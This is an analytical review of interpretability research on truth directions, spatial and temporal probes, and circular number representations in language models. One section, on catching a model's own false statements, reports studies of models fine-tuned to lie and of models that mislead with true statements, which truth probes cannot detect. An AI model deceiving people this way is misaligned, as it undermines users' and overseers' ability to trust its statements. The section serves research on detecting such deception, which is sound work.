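Earlier probes had already failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, followed an existing design to train small neural networks that classify statements as true or false from LLaMA 30b's activations. Depending on the layer, these probes judged 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements correctly, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the affirmative statements plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They concluded that the probes had learned something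 that correlates with truth in the training sentences. They also doubt that more varied training data would fix this, because a probe can always learn another correlate.

An accuracy of 37 per cent on a balanced test is worse than guessing, so these probes were ranking negated statements partly backwards. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. One can write their picture as

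**h** ≈ **m** + *t* **g** + *t p* **q**,

where **m** is an average activation, **g** points from false to true in all sentences, and **q** points from false to true in affirmative sentences but from true to false in negated ones. Subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives 2(**g** + **q**) for affirmative statements and 2(**g** − **q**) for negated ones. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements therefore points along **g** + **q**. How well it ranks negated statements depends on

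(**g** + **q**) · (**g** − **q**) = ‖**g**‖² − ‖**q**‖².

The probe tends to rank negations correctly if **g** is longer than **q**, ranks them backwards if **q** is longer, and does no better than chance if they are equally long. The relative lengths of **g** and **q** also account for the opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions in Marks and Tegmark's plots.

Bürger and colleagues found both directions in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models and built a probe around them. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), the probe fits a truth direction to affirmative and negated statements together, fits a second direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences, and classifies each statement by its projections onto the two. These findings are compatible with a single direction for truth, **g**, but researchers will not find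 it using affirmative sentences alone.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the test at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

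The lengths of **g** and **q** change accordingly. At layer 7, **q** accounts for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and **g** for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounts for about 0.33. After that, **g** accounts for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. That seems right for this model, and it makes any result from a single layer hard to interpret.

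In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures to the language models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in the Llama-2-7B models. They worked on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned to follow instructions. When the researchers replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the direction is a product of training.

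More capable models seem to have more consistent truth directions, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. They also used only one layer per model, so some of the difference between models may come from the choice of layer. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched in the instruction-tuned version.

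### Counting and arithmetic

A model can recall that Paris is in France, but it has to work out whether "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" is true. Poulis and colleagues tested statements like this, along with equations with one, two or three operations. The false equations were off by at most 10, so a rough estimate would not be enough to identify them.

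A probe trained on simple city statements transferred well to negations and to pairs of statements joined by "and", but poorly to counting over five cities. Training on harder statements did not fix this. A probe trained on counting over two cities, which a model can do by checking both, had an AUROC of 0.57 on five. A probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82 on new five-city statements, so the activations contained the information, but along another direction. In arithmetic, probes did well on equations with one operation but quickly got worse with more. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

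Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could distinguish the true equations from the false ones. If an 8-billion-parameter model cannot do a three-step sum without writing down the steps, its activations at the full stop may contain no truth value for a probe to find. The five-city result is stronger evidence against a universal direction, because a probe trained on that task did succeed.

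The truth direction also depends on the wording around a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best direction for simple city statements became almost perpendicular to the old one. The question also improved how well probes trained on one-step equations transferred to city statements, negations and conjunctions, raising the mean AUROC from 0.96 to 1.0. This suggests that the question makes the direction more widely shared across kinds of statements.

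### How a truth direction could arise

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that marking statements as true or false helps a model trained only to predict text, because false statements tend to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than other pages to make a second false claim. In 2,913 annotated news articles, about 2.1 per cent of the events with a definite label were labeled as not having happened. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is indirect, because an article can correctly report that something did not happen.

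They then built a transformer with a single attention layer and trained it on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as *France, Paris, Churchill, British*. In each sequence either both attributes were correct or both were random. Once the network has memorised the correct pairs, its attention layer adds a vector for the attribute that belongs to the subject and subtracts one for the attribute that actually appears. It does something similar for the subject. In simplified form, this leaves

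**r** = β(**u**_correct − **u**_actual) + α(**e**_matching − **e**_actual),

where the **u** vectors stand for attributes, the **e** vectors for subjects, and "matching" means the subject to which the attribute really belongs. For a true pair everything cancels and **r** is zero. For a false pair **r** points in a direction that depends on the particular error. A linear probe cannot yet separate the two, because the true pairs sit in the middle with the false ones all around them.

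Layer normalisation then rescales each activation to a fixed length. Suppose every activation also contains a shared vector **c** of length 1, perpendicular to **r**, and that **r** has length 2 for false pairs. After rescaling to length 1, the part along **c** is 1 for a true pair and 1/√(1² + 2²), or about 0.45, for a false one, so a probe along **c** can separate the two. The rescaling also makes the network's predictions of the second attribute more confident after a true pair and less confident after a false one, which lowers its loss.

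In a version with trainable embeddings and attention, where 99 per cent of the sequences were true, the network memorised the pairs within about 1,000 batches but encoded truth only after about 7,500. When all the sequences were true, no truth direction appeared. Ravfogel and colleagues also found that placing false sentences before a factual prompt made Llama-3-8B much less likely to complete it correctly, and that adding the mean difference between true and false activations partly reversed this effect. They do not claim that large models use the same mechanism, and these results fit other explanations.

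In the toy model, "true" means only that an attribute usually accompanies a subject in the training data, so a falsehood repeated often enough would count as true. The mechanism therefore shows how a model could learn a direction that works well on uncontroversial facts but tracks what people commonly say rather than whether it is true.

### Catching a model's own false statements

A lie detector has to work on what a model itself writes. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of a set of trivia questions 20 times, and 55.29 per cent of the answers were correct. They then applied a probe trained on simple factual statements. It accepted 80.26 per cent of the answers, and 64.06 per cent of those were correct, so the probe is useful as a filter. But these figures imply that it rejected only about 35 per cent of the wrong answers, which makes it a weak detector, though it kept about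 93 per cent of the correct ones. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses a similar method to choose among a model's answers, with a mean difference computed from just 50 labeled examples.

A wrong trivia answer is usually a mistake rather than a lie, since the model may have no better answer stored. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported tests on models that it had fine-tuned to lie. Asking such a model whether its own statement was truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, asking a version of the model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88. The researchers also tested truth probes, which scored no higher than 0.88 and so improved on the plain question by at most 0.06.

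A model can also mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could do this reliably. Even a perfect truth probe would not detect this, because it would correctly score the misleading statement as true. A probe with only two classes also classifies statements as true or false when the model has no basis for judging them, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a probe with more than two classes.

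### An experiment to separate truth from its correlates

Researchers can check whether a probe tracks truth or something correlated with it by testing statements where the two differ. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false, but many people believe it and the words are closely associated. A researcher could collect misconceptions that a model corrects when asked directly, then add the correct versions and the negations of both. If a probe trained on ordinary facts tracks truth, it should score the Canberra statement above the Sydney one, and the reverse when both are negated. If it scores the original Sydney statement higher, it is measuring common belief or word association.

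A direction that passes this test might still track what reliable sources say rather than what is true. Arithmetic can help distinguish the two, because hardly anyone has ever written down that 48,217 + 36,905 = 85,122. The transfer from one-step equations to city statements suggests that the direction involves more than popularity, but sums of small numbers are common in training text. Sums of larger numbers that the model can do without writing out the steps would be a cleaner test.

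The researcher should also push activations along the same direction for all these statements, and compare the effect with that of pushing along the *likely* direction and along random directions of equal length. Pushing along a truth direction should make the model accept both false negations and corrected misconceptions, whereas pushing towards probable text should have the wrong effect on many negations.

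An even more direct test would be to train Ravfogel and colleagues' toy network with a wrong attribute for some subjects in most of their sequences, and the right attribute only in sequences where everything else is true. If the trained network puts the common, wrong attribute on the true side, its direction measures frequency. If it puts the rarer, correct attribute there, frequency alone cannot explain the direction.

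## Do language models hold a map of the world?

The location of a place and the date of an event are easier to test for than truth, because anyone can look up the correct numbers and measure a prediction's error in kilometres or years. Gurnee and Tegmark used them to test whether a model trained only to predict text learns a mass of surface statistics or something closer to a model of the world the text describes. They did this by trying to extract a literal map from the model.

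### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places and three of items with dates. The world list contains cities, lakes, buildings and other places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The other two place lists cover the United States and New York City. The lists of items with dates contain historical figures from the past 3,000 years, with their year of death; songs, films and books released since 1950; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

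They fitted a ridge regression, a penalised linear probe, for each layer of Llama-2 to predict the coordinates or date from the activation at a name's last token. The table gives R² at 60 per cent of the model's depth, measured on names not used in the fitting.

| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | .881 | .911 |
| US places | 29,997 | .799 | .864 |
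| New York City places | 19,838 | .219 | .359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | .785 | .835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | .788 | .885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | .564 | .746 |

Accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The probes did worst on the New York list, which the authors expected, since most of its schools, bridges and housing blocks are obscure. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network hardly helped. For the 70B model, it raised the world score from .911 to .926 and lowered the New York score to .312.

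Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude barely changed the probe's performance, but putting ten random tokens before the name made it noticeably worse. For headlines, the probe worked best on a full stop added at the end, which fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that the full stop carries information about the whole statement.

### How country averages can pass for a map

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that these scores could be misleading. The activations might contain only a separate feature for each country, active for places in that country, rather than positions. A probe could multiply each feature by the country's average latitude and add up the results. It would then predict that every place is in the middle of its country, and the countries' locations would come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

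A small example shows how well such a "map" can score. Take three countries with three towns each:

| Country | Latitudes of its towns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44, 50, 56 | 50 |
| B | 14, 20, 26 | 20 |
| C | −16, −10, −4 | −10 |

The average of all nine towns is 20, and guessing 20 every time gives a total squared error of 5,616. Guessing each country's own average is wrong by 6 degrees for six of the towns, a total squared error of 6 × 36 = 216. So

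R² = 1 − 216/5,616 ≈ 0.96,

although this probe cannot tell the northernmost town in any country from the southernmost. Even a map that turns every country upside down, placing A's towns at 56, 50 and 44, has a squared error of only 864 and an R² of 0.85.

To test whether the activations hold only country features, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data, one at a time. If the activations held nothing else, the probe would have no latitude to assign to a country left out of its training data. They scored the predictions by proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position is. Zero is perfect and .5 is chance. For Llama-2-70B, the average error was .071 when a country's places were in the training data and .164 when they were not.

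The probe tended to put an unseen country in roughly the right position relative to the others, but not in the right absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They also concede that a nested set of features would explain the result. If the activations mark Spain as European as well as Spanish, a probe trained without data from Spain can still put it near the middle of Europe. Regional features alone could produce an error near .164. If a region contains about a fifth of all the places and the probe puts a town at the region's centre, usually no more than about a fifth of the places will be closer to the town's true position.

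The same test gives different results at other scales. Leaving out a US state raised the error from .121 to .188. Leaving out a New York borough raised it from .262 to .433, not far from chance. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error (.115 against .119). The probes also transferred between kinds of place. On the world list, leaving out a category raised the error only from .113 to .147, so cities and natural landmarks seem to share directions.

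### Neurons that follow place and time

A neuron in a transformer's MLP reads the residual stream through one set of weights and writes to it through another. Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found some whose activity tracks the location or date of every kind of item in their lists. They regard these neurons as strong evidence that the model uses location and date features, because the neurons formed during training on next-token prediction, without coordinates as labels.

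Their most direct test was on a single neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, whose activity has a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model a title and its creator followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would indicate the decade. They fixed the neuron's activity at a range of values and recorded the probabilities of the top five tokens. Changing this neuron alone changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. For comparison, they repeated the test on nine other neurons from the same layer.

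They did not report a matching experiment that moves a place. They set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's loss rose most. With one space neuron at zero, the loss on the word *Europe* after "Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in" rose by 1.97, so the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its original value. All ten of the worst-affected passages for this neuron concern Europe. For the other space neuron, all ten concern climate or temperature, and many end just before a code from the Köppen climate classification.

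These neurons clearly affect predictions, but a neuron for Europe or for tropical weather would also correlate with latitude or longitude. The time neurons are similarly ambiguous. Only two of their 20 worst-affected passages continue with digits of a year, and most of the others continue with a song or album title. The model may be using release dates to choose among a singer's albums, but a neuron for pop music of a certain period would have the same effect.

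### What word statistics already contain

Researchers had recovered geography from text long before this. In 2009 Louwerse and Zwaan estimated the relative locations of cities from the words that occur near their names, and in 2012 Louwerse and Benesh did the same for Middle-earth using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. A mathematical theory now derives such geometry from word co-occurrence. In 2021 Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard found that early language models predicted the locations of cities no better than static word embeddings did. Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that such studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and small models, the largest with 345 million parameters. Llama-2-70B has about 200 times as many. But they did not test static embeddings on their own lists.

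Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran that control on their world places and historical figures, using the same kind of probe and the same train-test split. He represented each name as the average of the static vectors for its words, so no network processed the name. With three standard sets of vectors, R² for coordinates was .50 (GloVe), .56 (Word2Vec) and .59 (fastText), and R² for year of death ranged from .42 to .57.

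Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors resemble those of place names further east, west, north or south. The names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, western ones to American universities such as *ucla* and *purdue*, and southern ones to words such as *dengue*. These associations narrow down a place's region without giving its coordinates.

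Averaging word vectors cannot distinguish two towns with the same name, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector. It learns this vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on places that have such a vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller open language model. Within-country *r* is the correlation between true and predicted positions after subtracting each country's average from both.

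| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country *r*, latitude / longitude | Median error, km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | .48 / .55 | .07 / .05 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | .79 / .79 | .25 / .11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | .77 / .81 | .21 / .13 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | .89 / .90 | .36 / .24 | 758 |

Vectors with no contextual processing match Pythia and come fairly close to Llama-2 in R². For year of death, they reach .80 against Llama-2's .82. Barenholtz acknowledges that the entity vectors have two advantages. They start with the identity of each place, which a language model must infer from the name, and they come from Wikipedia, the source of the lists. He offers them as proof that word associations can be enough, and does not claim that a language model works the same way.

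Pythia's median error is less than half that of the entity vectors, even though the two have about the same R². This can happen because R² is computed from squared errors, which give large errors extra weight. If nine places are off by 5 degrees and the tenth is off by 30, the average squared error is 112.5, the same as if all ten were off by about 10.6 degrees. Pythia probably puts most places fairly close to their true locations and a few very far away, while the entity vectors put most places moderately far off. For a typical place, the transformers are considerably more accurate than the matching R² suggests.

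### Geography inside countries

Much of the transformers' accuracy on places comes from getting the country right. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's true country, as in the three-country example, gives an R² of .96 for latitude and .97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models' scores. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country, which removed all ordering within countries, R² rose from .88 to .93 for latitude and .94 for longitude.

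Across all places that have a GloVe vector, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlate only weakly with true positions inside countries (.35 for latitude and .23 for longitude), though far more strongly than GloVe's (.06 and .05). Barenholtz concludes that Llama's advantage is smallest where a map should help most.

One of his own controls supports a more favorable view of the model. He removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything a linear function could predict from the country label. R² fell to about .01, as expected, but a new probe on what was left ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of .55 and .53. Differences between countries account for almost all the variance, so a probe for the whole world probably fits those at the expense of smaller differences. When he also removed the structure shared with static word vectors, the correlations fell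 only to .46 and .39, so averaged word vectors do not account for most of this ordering, though entity vectors might account for more.

The US list supports the same conclusion. All its places are in one country, yet the probe for Llama-2-7B reached .799 and the one for Llama-2-70B .864. Barenholtz did not analyse this list, which has a similar problem, because a probe could add up states instead of countries. Some of the names include the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The right controls would be a baseline that guesses the average position of each place's state, and entity vectors for the same places.

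Language models also show coarse knowledge when asked about coordinates. *GPSBench* (2026) asked models what was at a given pair of coordinates. The models named the right country in 59 to 97 per cent of cases and the exact city in 1 to 23 per cent. Some drop is inevitable because naming a city is much harder than naming a country. But of the answers that missed the city, 80.4 per cent still had the right country.

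### Why held-out countries and held-out continents seem to disagree

Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes do much better than chance on countries excluded from their training data. Barenholtz excluded whole continents and found that every method did worse than guessing the average. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from .89 for both coordinates to −.22 for latitude and −.64 for longitude.

The difference is partly due to the remaining training data. A probe trained without Peru can still learn from Ecuador, Bolivia and Chile, but one trained without the Americas has almost no examples of western longitudes beyond the Atlantic coasts of Europe and Africa, so it must extrapolate. The median error for places in the Americas was then 152.5 degrees of longitude, compared with 8 degrees for all places under a random split.

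The two metrics also measure different kinds of error. Suppose a town lies at 40° N, 100° W, and a probe predicts the right latitude but a longitude of 60° W, about 3,400 km away. If only 15 in 100 places have predictions closer to the town's true position, its proximity error is .15, similar to the figure for unseen countries. R² uses the square of the full 40-degree error, regardless of where the other predictions fall. A map with roughly the right arrangement but the wrong scale or offset can therefore have a low proximity error and a negative R².

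The same error lowers R² more when the area is small. In the three-country example, suppose a probe puts A's towns in the right order but 10 degrees too far south. Its R² on A alone is 1 − 300/72, or about −3.2, because the towns differ so little from their average. Barenholtz avoids this problem by pooling the predictions for all five continents before calculating R², so the negative scores reflect large errors.

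Missing longitudes cannot fully explain why a probe trained without Europe misplaces European locations. Canada and Kazakhstan share many of Europe's latitudes, so the training data includes many places at those latitudes. For Llama-2-7B, the probe's median latitude error for European places was still 34.4 degrees, compared with 3 degrees under a random split. If one direction in the activations represented latitude everywhere, a probe trained on the other continents should have found it and worked for Europe too. This is the best evidence against a single global coordinate system that a linear probe can read. It comes from one layer of a 7B model, and the 70B model may do better.

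The results were slightly better for time. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and left each out in turn. Llama-2-7B's R² was .19 and Pythia's was .11, while all the static vectors he tested scored below zero. The transformers seem to contain some information about the order of periods that static vectors lack.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues found a similar limit in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), using only the vectors that commercial embedding models return. They defined an axis by subtracting the vectors of places at opposite extremes, then ranked other places along it. Rank correlations (Kendall's τ) with the true order were .615 for latitude and .795 for longitude. Their time axes could order dates between the examples used to define them, but could not reliably order dates outside that range. They attribute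 this to gradual change in what people write about, rather than to an abstract axis of time.

Feuerstein and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the vectors encode grounded information about the world. They did not compare them with static vectors, so they have not answered Barenholtz's argument. In a further experiment on longitude, they included the country in each place name, as in "Manhattan, United States", which makes sorting by country even easier.

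### Moving a city inside the network

Barenholtz's control applies only to what a probe can read. As he notes, it cannot rule out that a model uses position when it answers. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *More than Correlation* by changing the position that a probe reads from the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

The researchers gave the model prompts ending "is located in the country of" and took the layer 12 activation at the last token of the city's name. Using a probe that predicts the city's position from this activation, they calculated which small change to the activation would bring the predicted position closer to the true one. They made that change and repeated the process 80 times before letting the model complete the prompt. Moving the prediction closer to the true position raised accuracy by only 0.0018, or about one extra correct answer in 550, while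 moving it away in a second version reduced accuracy to almost nothing.

Accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points to nearly zero, so it must have started at around 50 per cent. The model therefore had plenty of room to improve, though Chen and colleagues suggest that it was already near its best.

Another possible explanation is the method's arithmetic. With a linear probe and squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error by a fixed factor. If steps towards the target multiply it by 0.95, about 2 per cent is left after 80 steps, and the activation has little further to move. Steps in the opposite direction multiply the error by 1.05, so after 80 steps it is about 50 times as large. By then the activation may be far outside the range that later layers normally receive, which alone could make the model fail.

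In a more specific experiment, Chen and colleagues edited the activation for Tokyo so that the probe gave the coordinates of Buenos Aires. They measured the effect with a separate classifier that they had trained on GPT-Neo's last layer, not with the model's own next word. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected if the model used a map. But the change was too small to alter the classifier's answer.

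In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Williams (2025) also objects that an edit that moves a city towards its true location may move it towards the words that usually accompany its country. Chen and colleagues did not compare the two. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to match either the real geography or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more.

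The evidence is better for numbers that a model states outright. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions in a model's activations that predict its own answers about six properties, including latitude, longitude and year of birth. When they pushed Llama-2-13B's activations along one birth-year direction, its answer for the philosopher Karl Popper moved from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1932 and then 1941. Pushing the other way gave earlier years, first 1887, then 1619, then 1815. So the direction affects the stated year, but not regularly.

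How much an intervention experiment proves depends on where the researchers intervene. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) studies object layouts rather than geography. The researchers added a spatial direction at the final token, just before the model named where an object was. The model's answer matched the added direction in all 100 cases for *above* and all 100 for *below*, but in only 5 of 100 for *behind*. An edit this late may make the word *above* more likely without changing any internal representation of the layout.

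### What would show that a model uses coordinates

A good test would change where the model represents a city while keeping it in the same country. Suppose a researcher edits the activation for Marseille so that a probe reads the coordinates of Lille, about 830 km to the north. If the model calculates from position, its answers should now put Marseille closer to Brussels than to Barcelona and give it a cooler climate. Its answers about country, currency and language should stay the same. If the model relies only on country membership, none of these answers should change.

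The size of the change matters too. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, edited a graded property of verbs to chosen values and found that a model's sentence structures shifted systematically. A researcher could use the same approach to move Marseille a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to Lille, writing down the expected distances in advance. Edits of equal size in random directions would again serve as a control. An edit towards Lille's static entity vector would give the comparison Williams asks for.

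If moving Marseille along an ordinary linear probe's direction changed nothing, the model might still use the city's position, encoded along a different direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that linear probes often find directions with little effect on a model's output. Restricting probes to directions that do affect the output improved the median steering result by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3 per cent.

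Another way to separate position from word associations is to use a place whose name has none. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained models on the distances and directions between known cities and places identified only by a number, such as "City 50337", and then asked about the country and the food there. The number has no regional vocabulary associated with it, so the model has to infer the location from the distances and directions. Adding an intervention would make the test more informative. If a probe trained on ordinary cities could read the numbered city's position, and editing that position changed the model's answers about distances that were not in its training data, word associations with the name could not explain the result.

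## Circular and helical representations of days, months and numbers

A circle can represent the twelve months in order while keeping December next to January, which a straight line cannot do. Because a circle takes two dimensions, a probe that looks for a single direction will miss it. In 2022, Tegmark's group found such circles in small networks that had learned modular addition. Researchers have since found them in language models too, where their function is harder to determine.

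### Clocks and pizzas

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer can add on such a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call its method the clock algorithm. Modulo 12, each number *n* sits at an angle of 30° × *n*. So 9 is at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. A network works with coordinates rather than angles, so it needs the trigonometric identities for a sum:

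cos(270° + 150°) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°. The network then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(30° × (9 + 5 − *c*)). The score is 1 for *c* = 2, 0.87 for *c* = 1 and *c* = 3, and −1 for *c* = 8.

Both identities multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this, but an MLP cannot easily multiply. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with attention held constant. The constant-attention network also learned circles and added correctly, but its outputs did not fit the clock formula.

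It averages the two points instead. In the example modulo 12, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210°. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, at either 30° or 210°. Each answer has its own line, and the areas nearest to each line look like slices of a pizza. To find the right slice the network has to double the angle, because twice 30° and twice 210° both lead to 60°. Absolute values do this approximately, and an MLP can compute them easily. For a midpoint (*x*, *y*),

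|*x*| − |*y*| = 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18

(|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|) / √2 = (0.68 − 0.18) / 1.41 = 0.35

The point (0.18, 0.35) is at an angle of about 63°, closest to the number 2. The trained network used a more complicated sum of the same type.

The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 9 and 3 have the same midpoint as 8 and 2, the centre, although their sums are 0 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but many come close. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one is closer together on another. Accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, compared with 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

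This weakness also helps identify which algorithm a network uses. In a pizza network, the correct answer's score shrinks as the two inputs get further apart on the circle, while in a clock network it doesn't depend on that distance. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation among all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the normal one. They also compared how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the responses should be the same. Their similarity was 99 per cent in the first network and 33 per cent in the second.

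They then trained many networks with different shares of attention, from none to all. As this share rose, the networks switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Plotting the results gives a phase diagram like the one for water, with algorithms in place of ice and liquid. Both algorithms start from the same circle, so finding a circle reveals little about which one a network uses. Circles also do not always form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers.

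### Weekdays and months in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such shapes in language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They first defined what it means for a feature to need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like dog breeds that each have a separate direction. A feature that cannot be split this way is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other however the axes are turned. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical one to be 0. Real activations meet the definition only to some degree, so Engels and colleagues scored them instead of classifying them as reducible or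 irreducible.

They searched for circles with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Two directions would be enough to span a circle, but the autoencoder would need both for almost every point, and training penalises using many directions at once. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring directions are similar, so grouping similar ones should recover the whole circle.

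Engels and colleagues sorted the dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups and ranked them by how irreducible they were. The groups for weekdays (9th), years of the twentieth century (15th) and months (28th) each had their members arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The researchers found few other interpretable shapes and do not know whether more exist.

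They then asked three models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, with one question for every combination of day or month and number of steps.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affects the answer by editing it. They fitted a map from the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle, moved that point to a different day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the log-probability of the new day's answer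 was on average 2.58 higher than that of the original answer, which makes it about 13 times as likely. The circle from the autoencoder gave a smaller lead of 2.01 but worked better in other layers. Two layers earlier, its lead was 2.32, while the map fitted in layer 8 had almost no effect.

So these models read the day from the circle. But the experiment does not show that they add by rotating, because the edit changes an input to the sum, which would change the answer under any method of adding. Both models also failed at plain modular sums such as 5 + 3 modulo 7, which suggests that they do not add by rotating.

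### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition does not wrap round, yet Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles there as well. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the time. They describe the activation for a number *a* as a weighted combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and

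cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" calls the shape that represents numbers a generalized helix, because an ordinary helix combines a line with one circle and this shape combines a line with four. The circles have periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even numbers. For 37, the four circles give the remainders 1, 2, 7 and 37.

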